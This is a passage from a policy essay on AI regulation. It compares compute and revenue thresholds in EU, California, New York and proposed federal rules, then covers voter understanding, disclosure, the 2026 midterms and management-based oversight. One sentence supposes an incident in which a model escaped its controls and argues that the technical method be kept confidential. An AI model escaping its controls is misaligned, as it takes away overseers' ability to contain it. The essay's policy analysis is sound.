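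New York's original RAISE Act required a model to have cost at least $100 million in compute, and it also covered models distilled from larger ones. The amendments of March 2026 removed the cost requirement, which extended the law to cheaper training runs, and the distillation provision, which narrowed it. Removing the distillation provision is hard to defend, because distillation is one of the main ways to get a capable model with little compute.

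California's SB 53 shows how a series of "and" conditions can add up. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that September, lists the changes its author had made to meet opponents' concerns. Three of them affected coverage:

- The revenue line for large developers rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The bill stopped covering general-purpose models below the compute threshold.
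- The Attorney General lost the power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The Department of Technology would advise the Legislature each year instead.

A developer with $300 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have counted as a large developer under the lower revenue threshold. Under the final text, it only has to publish a basic report on each model, not a safety framework.

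The second change matters more. A company with $10 billion in revenue easily meets the financial test, but SB 53 imposes no duties on it for a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. Even if the company has another model above the compute threshold, the law only encourages it to report incidents involving the smaller one. Given McCandlish's disclosure about Anthropic's 2026 models, this gap affects models at the frontier.

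The third change prevented officials from closing the gap themselves. The same amendments also made some categories of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm, which was one of the conditions that later kept the Hugging Face breach outside the law.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a hybrid that would fix much of this. A law could cover any company with at least one model above the compute threshold, then apply its duties to all of the company's risky activities, including those involving smaller models. California could keep its threshold at 10^26 and would need to change only the scope of the duties. The hybrid would still miss a company whose models all fell below the threshold.

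### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic's proposal lowers the compute threshold but adds a size test. *Politico* published the leaked draft on 16 October 2026. The next day David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned that the proposal would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

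Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated the call for federal rules in late November. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes the reception outside the company as chilly. David Sacks then objected that start-ups would find the costs harder to absorb than large companies would. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

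Sacks is right about a compute threshold used alone, because a well-funded start-up can afford the roughly $7 million that a 10^25 FLOP training run costs. But Anthropic's framework covers only developers that meet both the compute threshold and a size test. A start-up with $60 million in AI revenue and $200 million in research spending would be exempt however much compute it used. Its revenue would have to triple twice, to $540 million, before the law applied. If the bill keeps the framework's size test, Sacks's warning applies only to start-ups that have become large companies.

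As computing gets cheaper, almost every serious developer will pass 10^25 operations of training compute, and only the financial conditions will determine which ones are covered. Anthropic would adjust the revenue threshold for inflation but not for the industry's growth, so the number of covered companies would probably rise. But most of them could afford to publish a framework and hire an evaluator.

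The comparison with 10^27 is also less damaging than it sounds. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26, so a threshold near the size of the largest training runs would exempt several of the models the law is meant to cover. For large developers, 10^25 is the better threshold. Anthropic's formula would exempt a small company with a dangerous model, which is nearly the opposite of the weakness Sacks describes.

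The draft sets a far stricter condition for its strongest power, blocking a model. The government could do this only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking would do to the developer, users and the public, but would not be required to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

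A severe power needs a more precise trigger than a reporting duty does. The numbers of deaths and dollars are less precise than they look, because nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of such a disaster. The case would therefore depend on competing experts, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. Cimino replied that the figures came from California law and that it is probably time to re-evaluate them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company will revise the draft.

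### Five cases

Applying the triggers to particular systems shows where they differ. Four of these cases are invented, and one is real.

- An efficient frontier model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Its American developer has $10 billion in AI revenue.
- A large harmless model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP but is much weaker than the leading models. It belongs to a start-up with $80 million in revenue and $300 million in research spending.
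- Evo 2 is a model of DNA that the non-profit Arc Institute released in 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, or about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.
- A hiring tool from a small software company ranks job applicants, and employers rely on its ranking alone.
- An unreleased internal model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It belongs to the same developer as the efficient model.

| Case | EU compute line | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | $1 billion research trigger | Hiring rules (EU and New York City) |
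|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient frontier model | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Large harmless model | Yes, unless the developer rebuts it | Yes, lighter duties | Yes, fewer duties | No | No | No |
| Evo 2 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hiring tool | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Unreleased internal model | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The table assumes that the large developer spends more than $1 billion a year on research. New York's and Illinois's compute thresholds give the same results as California's. South Korea's law has a separate list of high-impact uses that includes hiring. China's filing rule would depend on whether the company offered the system to the Chinese public.

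SB 53 covers the unreleased model because it applies once a developer starts a large enough training run. How far the EU's Act applies to internal models is still unsettled.

Evo 2 meets none of the triggers in the table. Biden's revoked order would have covered it, because the order set a separate limit of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and Evo 2's training used about 22 times that much. It would have been covered although its developers had already left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Changing the general threshold is a bad way to deal with such models, because a threshold low enough to cover Evo 2 would also cover a great many ordinary chatbots.

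No single formula gives a good result in all five cases. Anthropic's framework handles the three general-purpose models sensibly, and a separate biology limit and a list of uses would cover the other two. Legislators can keep each rule's costs down by applying it only to systems that meet all of its conditions. They can then pass several rules, so that a system covered by any one of them has duties suited to the danger that rule addresses.

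The test is seriously limited because it stipulates that the second model is harmless, which no official would know. Five hand-picked cases also can't measure recall or precision, or show whether a covered company would behave more safely. Small changes to the cases would alter the results too. For example, if a start-up with $50 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending had built the efficient frontier model, Anthropic's framework and the $1 billion trigger would both miss it.

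### Changing the line later

These numbers will all become outdated, so the power to change them matters almost as much as their initial values. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the compute threshold by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

California is slower because only a new statute can enact the Department of Technology's yearly advice, and ordinary statutes there take effect the following January. If efficiency keeps improving at its recent pace, a given capability may by then need only a third as much compute as it did when the department reported. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department adjust the threshold by rule, without waiting for Congress.

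A reasonable argument for California's approach is that elected legislators should decide who has legal duties, and that a company planning a training run needs to know an official won't change the threshold partway through. A statute could address both concerns by letting an agency choose any threshold between 10^25 and 10^26, with six months' notice. Anthropic's framework calls for yearly review by an agency, but Hashim objects that the leaked draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Since the draft also overrides state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could strengthen those parts.

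The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to replace the fixed number with a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which a federal AI centre would update. Such a definition would cover efficient models that are dangerous and exempt large ones that are harmless. Anthropic expects that a capability threshold may become necessary as training gets cheaper.

Ball and Ramakrishnan identify the danger in relying on dangerous abilities alone: if a developer takes on legal duties only after finding such an ability in its model, it has a reason not to look. The duty to test should therefore depend on compute or spending, so that a developer cannot avoid it by declining to run an evaluation.

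## Which of these measures can voters understand and act on?

Few voters could say whether a law should apply to AI models from 10^25 FLOP of training compute or from 10^26. How much that matters depends on whether democratic control requires voters only to set the goals of AI policy, to judge the results at elections, or to understand the rules themselves.

| What voters do | What they need to know | Measures that help |
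|---|---|---|
| Set goals | Which harms they most want to prevent, and what they would give up | Hardly any |
| Judge results | Whether harm is rising or falling, and who is responsible | Accident rates, named incidents, named uses |
| Understand the rules | What triggers a duty, and why | Triggers a non-specialist can grasp, such as user numbers or revenue |

In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that citizens should choose society's aims and leave the means to legislators and experts. A compute threshold is a means, much like a bridge's load limit, and few people think load limits are undemocratic because voters can't check the engineering. But citizens who choose only the aims still need some way to judge results, so they can tell whether officials are pursuing those aims.

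Judging results is hard because voters need to know who was responsible as well as how much harm occurred. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that voters punish governments for things no government controls. Their best-known example is a series of shark attacks in New Jersey in 1916, which they say cost President Woodrow Wilson votes in the beach counties. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall re-examined the case in 2018 and found little evidence that shark attacks affect presidential elections. Even if Fowler and Hall are right, voters will struggle to assign blame for AI's effects, because a rise in unemployment or online fraud can have many causes.

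In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) applies the political scientist Mark Bovens's three parts of accountability to AI oversight. Outsiders must be able to see what a company or official did (information), and a competent body must be able to demand a justification (debate) and impose consequences (judgment). That body need not be the electorate. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI medical devices as strong on all three parts because the agency publishes summaries of its decisions, holds advisory committee hearings and can issue recalls. This system works even though few patients read the summaries.

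The break-in at Hugging Face produced plenty of information and some debate. OpenAI researchers described their investigation at a security conference, and members of Congress sent questions to the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety. Judgment was weaker, because California had already said that SB 53 did not require the incident to be reported.

Under Philip Pettit's theory of non-domination, people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it, so they need a practical way to challenge decisions. Rost applies this to COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Defendants can't inspect the program or contest its inputs. A published error rate would do little to help an individual defendant, who needs to know that software produced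 the score, what data it used and how to appeal. This is the strongest argument for telling people about each use of AI that affects them, and it applies equally to New York's job applicants.

### What people want and whom they trust

Americans mostly agree that the government should regulate AI more. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of respondents to a nationally representative survey said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42% expected a negative one.

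Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 67% had "not too much" or no confidence in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively". Fewer, 59%, had that little confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

People can want more regulation and still doubt the regulator. If the Annenberg and Pew figures describe the same public, at least 32% of adults hold both views (65 + 67 − 100). One way to satisfy these people is to have independent experts do the testing. Gallup, in research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found that majorities favour such testing as well as government regulation.

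Answers about trust also depend on who is in office. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in government regulation of AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. An agency meant to last through several presidencies can't rely on either party's current opinion of it.

Public knowledge of AI is patchy. In December 2022, Pew quizzed 11,004 adults on six everyday uses of AI, and 30% identified all six. About half knew that email services use it to filter spam. Chatbots have since made AI far more familiar, but Gallup's 2026 survey with Bentley University found that negative views had risen along with familiarity in every age group. Among adults under 30, 47% said AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. These results give little reason to attribute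 public hostility to ignorance, or to expect it to fade as people use AI more.

These surveys provide good evidence about goals but almost none about triggers. Someone can answer that the government has done "too little" without having heard of SB 53 or any other AI law. If a pollster asked whether the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26, people would pick one, but legislators should ignore the result.

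### The midterm elections of November 2026

American voters acted on AI in November 2026, mostly by voting against data centres, the buildings that house its chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, reports that voters sided against data centres in all but one of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters opposed having a new data centre nearby, and 56% said AI and data centres were at least a major factor in their vote for Congress.

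That second question combines two subjects, so the 56% includes people worried about their electricity bills and people worried about rogue AI. AI was also not the main issue of the election. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important one. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving roughly three in ten for all other issues combined.

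Data centres are very easy for voters to act on, and a case in Piqua, Ohio, met all three of Bovens's conditions. Meta plans to build a $1 billion data centre in the city of 20,000 people, and it would use up to 1.4 gigawatts. Residents could see where it would go and which officials had backed it, and they voted to recall the mayor and two city commissioners.

A data centre is a poor proxy for how AI affects people. If Meta filled the Piqua site with a million Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about three days. If the project were stopped, Meta could build elsewhere, and the vote would not change how the company tests its models. Residents had good reasons to vote on noise, water and power, but they were not voting on AI safety, and politicians who treat the results as a mandate for a particular safety law are reading too much into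 them.

The industry's campaign money is no easier to interpret. AI super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Of the two opposing networks, Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

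Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a lower combined total of $21.3 million. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters opposed the RAISE Act.

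Both networks then mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election seats by late October. The biggest exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*) found that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, though much of that money came from crypto companies. A swing to the Democrats explains much of this. Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those Public First supported for wanting stricter rules.

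Knowing who funds a campaign can help voters who know little about a policy. In 1988 Californians voted on five complicated ballot measures on car insurance. Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 voters as they left the polls and reported in *Shortcuts versus Encyclopedias* (1994) that poorly informed voters who knew which measures the insurance industry supported voted much like well-informed ones. This shortcut works less well for AI because the industry is divided. A voter who learns that a candidate is backed by "AI money" also needs to know which company it came from and what that company wants.

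### What restaurant grades can teach

Many AI laws assume that publishing information will change how companies behave. The most famous evidence for this comes from Los Angeles County, which introduced letter grades for restaurant hygiene in 1998. Restaurants posted the grades in their windows. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) and found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

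Later research has undermined the finding that the grades reduced illness. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader improved the data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They point out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history hit the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced its grades, so hospital admissions there would have fallen anyway. Other southern counties showed the same improvement without changing their grading.

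The higher scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because inspectors may become more generous once a low grade can drive customers away. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), which draws on more than 700,000 inspections, Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A, so the grade didn't help people choose where to eat. AI developers who choose their own safety tests have even more opportunity to inflate their results.

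*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, examines a range of disclosure laws and concludes that disclosure works when it becomes part of decisions people already make. Users must receive the information when they are making the choice, in a form they understand, and must have a real alternative. The company must then notice that people are choosing differently and find it worthwhile to improve. The book counts restaurant grades as a success, though later evidence weakens that example. Its conditions are still a sensible checklist, since a failure at any step would stop disclosure from working.

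| AI measure | When someone could use it | Can a non-specialist understand it? |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes per million miles | Choosing a ride, or voting on robotaxi rules | Yes, beside the figure for human drivers |
| A named use, such as software that ranks job applicants | Applying for the job, or appealing | Yes |
| Number of users | Rarely | Yes |
| Test scores | Choosing a model | Partly |
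| Summary of training data | Rarely, except for copyright holders | Partly |
| Training compute | Almost never | No |

Accident rates are the easiest of these measures for voters to understand and act on. A passenger can use Waymo's record to choose between a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi, and the company will notice if passengers leave. A notice that software is being used for a named purpose, such as hiring, is nearly as useful where people have an alternative, but a job applicant who dislikes the software may need the job too much to withdraw. The notice is then useful mainly as grounds for an appeal, which Pettit's theory requires.

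Disclosure can also work through specialists. American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals since the late 1980s. Few voters know how dangerous a pound of toluene is, but journalists and investors read the first published figures. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that the companies listed lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the figures came out.

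FLOP counts could work the same way only to a limited extent, because less training compute isn't clearly better in the way that less toluene is. A high total might mean a dangerous model or just an inefficient developer. Specialists could still use published totals to check whether a law covers the models it should, and that would be reason enough to publish them. Incident reports are more like the chemical release figures, since a journalist can explain a break-in to readers who don't know what a FLOP is.

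### What governments keep from voters

California withholds incident reports from the public. SB 53, as published by AGORA, exempts both these and whistleblowers' reports from the state's public-records law. The yearly summary of incidents must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Some of this secrecy is justified. A full account of how a model escaped its controls could help someone repeat the attack, and a detailed complaint from a small safety team could identify the employee who made it. Companies may also describe their mistakes more frankly in private. But secrecy also prevents voters from connecting an incident to a company. The industry has so few leading developers that almost any useful detail might reveal whose model was involved, so officials who keep companies anonymous could end up publishing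 little more than the number of incidents.

Under SB 53, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the Legislature and the governor after strongly considering the security risks. Legislators could then question a company on voters' behalf, but the law doesn't require either office to share a report. It does require developers who redact their own published documents to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as security allows, and to keep the full version for five years.

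A better rule would publish the basic facts and withhold the dangerous details. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. California could similarly name the company and summarize the incident after a fixed period, while keeping the technical method confidential for as long as necessary.

The federal government went further and withheld the rules themselves. In August 2026 the White House completed a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit frontier models for up to 30 days of government review before release. The review covers the models' hacking abilities. The Center for AI Safety reported that officials briefed the leading developers at a closed-door meeting on 4 August and did not plan to publish the details. Democratic senators asked for a public framework, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative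 think tank, filed a freedom-of-information request.

Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports that the framework covers models with "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks" but defines neither term clearly. It quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who accepts there may be good reason to classify the benchmark but sees no reason to hide how the programme works. Chilson is right, because although test questions need protecting, it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing which models qualify, who reviews them or what happens when one fails.

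Without those facts, outsiders can't assign blame. If a reviewed model later caused a disaster, voters would not know whether the company had ignored a warning, the reviewers had missed the danger, or the rules had never required the reviewers to look for it. The secrecy also makes Bovens's second step nearly impossible, because a congressional committee can't ask officials to justify a decision against a standard it hasn't seen.

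### Asking a few citizens to learn more

Most voters would not have time to study the rules even if they were published. In a citizens' assembly or jury, organizers choose a small group of people, usually by lottery, and pay them to hear experts and deliberate for several days. In 2019 two British juries of 18 people each considered whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions, if it couldn't fully do both. According to *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021), the jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, but valued explanations at least as highly as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice.

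This answer is more useful than any from the opinion polls because it specifies what a regulator should require in each setting. It also suggests that ordinary people, given five days, can reason well about rules based on use. It is doubtful that they could do the same for a compute threshold, because the dispute over 10^25 and 10^26 is mainly about facts, such as how fast algorithms improve, on which a jury has no special authority.

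The public can also give input without deliberating. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic trained a small model on the resulting principles. It showed less bias on BBQ than a comparison model and performed about as well on tests of language and mathematics. Participants set the goals and engineers translated them into training, but Anthropic alone decided whether to use the result.

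Official assemblies can have the same weakness. During its presidency of the EU Council, Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends in early 2024 to discuss the future of AI in Europe. But EU negotiators had already reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023. An assembly is far more likely to influence a law if legislators convene it before they draft the law and promise to answer its recommendations publicly.

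### A ballot proposal with six triggers

California's initiative system could in principle let voters write the triggers themselves. Oldham (2026), in *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, proposed a law covering companies that do substantial frontier AI research in the state, have models above a capability threshold, and meet at least two of six conditions:

- a valuation above $10 billion
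- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI products
- a training run above 10^26 FLOP
- more than 500 employees working on AI

Requiring a company to meet two of six conditions is a sensible way to combine imperfect measures, because a company can't avoid the law by staying below one threshold or fall under it because of a single unusual figure. A revenue test would miss Safe Superintelligence, but the company would have met the scale test through its fundraising and its reported valuation of $32 billion. Most voters could also understand five of the six conditions.

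Until a new state commission defined the capability threshold, a model would meet it if it exceeded 10^26 FLOP, could work on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human intervention, or could pass at least three professional licensing exams from a list that included law, medicine and accounting. Voters can understand what it means to pass the bar exam, but AI models have been passing it since 2023, so the exams would no longer separate frontier models from ordinary ones. The proposal exempted models that anyone can download and modify, although developers would have had to assess the risks before releasing them.

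The measure's full text runs to 28 pages. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the seven appointed commissioners could have delayed some increases in a model's capabilities and fined companies up to 20% of their California revenue. The commission would have cost tens of millions of dollars a year, generally paid from fees and penalties. A voter who supported the measure would therefore have endorsed its goals, including protection from job losses and loss of human control, and trusted appointed experts to choose most of the numbers.

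After the analyst's review in January 2026, the proposal's supporters still had to collect 546,651 valid signatures to put it on the ballot, and it is unclear whether they did.

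## Would deferring to developers work better?

Every measure examined so far leaves something out, and several go out of date within a year or two. Legislators could instead defer to developers on standards, tests and safeguards. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has said, "I would much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries." Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* quotes this remark and rejects it. It argues that social media companies had the same freedom for 20 years, and that the results included invasions of privacy and the spread of misinformation.

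The case for deference is stronger than that history suggests. A developer has the training records, the failed experiments and versions of the model without safeguards, and can examine them the day a problem appears, while an agency starts with none of these. Any number the agency writes into a rule also soon becomes outdated. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects a capability that is expensive today to become about ten times cheaper within 12 months, as algorithms improve and computing gets cheaper.

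A bad proxy can make a problem worse. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a ban on using race as a variable in AI systems. A model could still discriminate by zip code, which often correlates with race, and the ban could prevent developers from finding and correcting this. Even a harmless proxy takes up engineers' time, because they have to document safe models when they could be testing risky ones.

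These arguments show that developers know more than officials, but not that developers will use that knowledge in the public's interest. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that their incentives differ from the public's. A company that delays a launch bears most of the cost, whereas most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Schuett and colleagues would therefore start with broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and have regulators and outside experts watch closely how developers apply them. The rules would become more specific as regulators learned. This sequence is sensible, but it only works if regulators have the staff to carry it out.

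### Firms write the plan and the state checks it

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe a way to use a company's knowledge without depending entirely on its goodwill. A government that wants safe meat can tell plants which equipment to use, or limit the bacteria in the finished product. Under management-based regulation, it requires each plant to work out how its meat could become contaminated and write a plan to prevent it. The law sets out what a plan must cover, the company chooses the precautions, and inspectors check the plan, the company's records or both.

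The best approach depends on how easily officials can measure the harm and how much firms differ from one another or change over time.

| | Firms are alike and stable | Firms vary or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is easy to measure | Specify the equipment or limit the harm | Limit the harm |
| Harm is hard to measure | Specify the equipment | Require a plan |

Coglianese and Crum argue that AI generally belongs in the bottom right-hand corner. Its uses range from detecting cancer to recommending films, developers keep changing their models, and an MIT database lists more than 1,000 risks. Driverless cars are an exception, because officials can measure crashes per mile and limit the harm directly.

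Food safety offers the best evidence on how these plans work. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the hazards at each stage of production, choose the points where they could control them, and set a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature. Plants also had to check that they were meeting the limits, correct any failures and keep records. Salmonella then fell by 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Illness from the seven main food-borne bacteria that officials track fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001.

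Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that these before-and-after comparisons don't rule out other causes. For example, after Massachusetts required firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, their use of those chemicals fell by 41% in nine years and emissions fell by 87%. But many other New England states without comparable programmes also cut emissions faster than the national average. Coglianese and Crum cite later studies that found real reductions in both pollution and food poisoning. But in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash doubt that the benefits are large or reliable enough for this to be society's main approach to protecting the environment.

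The inspection record is more worrying. In 2000–01 the department examined 47 plants in depth and found significant violations in 44. In 42 cases the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. The department already had inspectors in every plant, but they could check only whether the plant followed its plan, not judge the plan itself. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. An AI agency with too few experts would have the same problem, and developers change their models far more often than meat plants change their production lines.

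Coglianese and Lazer also use a simple model to show when a firm will carry out its plan. If *M* is what the firm gains by doing so (a negative number if it loses money) and *P* is the penalty it expects for ignoring the plan, the firm will act only if:

*M* > −*P*

California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Suppose a developer has promised a safeguard that would delay a launch and cost $20 million, and the state has a 50% chance of detecting a breach. The expected penalty for one violation is then at most $500,000, so the fine alone isn't enough reason for the developer to keep its promise. The fine would have to exceed $40 million to change the decision. Damage to the company's reputation could make up the difference, but only if the public learns of the breach.

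Higher fines also encourage companies to promise less, since that is another way to reduce their risk of a penalty. A company that writes its own plan has little reason to list a hazard that would be expensive to fix and inspectors are unlikely to notice. Regulators therefore have to judge how ambitious the plan is as well as whether the company follows it.

### When a manufacturer certifies its own aircraft

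The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when the regulator cannot do this. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes some Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf. The FAA certified the first MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

Investigators linked both crashes to MCAS, flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down when a single sensor misread the plane's angle. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within four seconds. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and described the condition as "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that Boeing withheld this result from the FAA. It also found several cases in which Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA had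 failed to alert the agency to possible safety problems.

The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, its Office of Inspector General, reported in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the process did not ensure that the Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA were independent enough. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, goes further and concludes that the FAA had been captured by the company it was supposed to oversee. In both accounts, the FAA depended on Boeing for information it needed to challenge the company.

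Aviation had an excellent safety record before these crashes, and the FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades. So delegation can be safe when the regulator understands the work and employees can report bad news. AI regulators are in a weaker position than the FAA was, because they have no comparable body of engineering standards, fewer experienced staff, and no long record of accidents to learn from. Reform may also be slow. The inspector general's website still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open. A later audit found that the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production was still weak, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*.

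### From promises to state standards

Existing and proposed AI rules leave very different amounts to the developer.

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | The company | Researchers and journalists | Bad publicity |
| California's SB 53 | The company, on subjects the law lists | The Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
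| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts, though the company chooses its own risk limits | The EU's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |
| Outside verification, as in the FRONTIER Act | Partly the company, through its safety framework | A licensed outside body | Depends on the law |
| California's November 2026 proposals | The state | Independent testers and the state | Could include an emergency shutdown |

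SB 53 is a light form of management-based regulation. A large developer must publish a safety framework and review it every year. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, the framework must cover, among other subjects, how the company governs itself, follows recognized standards, and identifies and reduces major risks. The developer must then follow the framework and must not make materially false statements about it. The law doesn't set a limit on risk or specify which tests a model must pass. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

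The case for starting by deferring to developers is that, as AEI argues, the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. SB 53 improves on voluntary promises by making them enforceable. But it exposes the most careful company to the most possible violations, because that company makes the most promises.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more demanding. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it meets its duties under the AI Act some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. For the most capable models, signatories must set measurable limits on risk, give the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it, and usually bring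 in outside evaluators. The company still proposes the limits, but an official can ask it to justify them.

### How well companies have kept their promises

Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024, covering subjects such as outside testing and security. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company on the public evidence that it had kept its promises. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Outsiders couldn't tell whether those 11 had kept this promise, though they may have protected their weights and reasonably kept the arrangements secret.

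Twenty companies eventually signed the commitments launched at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which included publishing a safety framework, but only 12 had published one by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded those 12 on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Hardly any of the frameworks put a number on the risk the company would accept or specified which capabilities would make it pause development.

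The researchers chose demanding criteria, and a company's practices may be better than its document suggests. But SB 53 made such documents mandatory only weeks later, in January 2026, so the scores are a fair guide to the documents' quality when that duty began. The law did not require developers to fill the gaps the researchers found.

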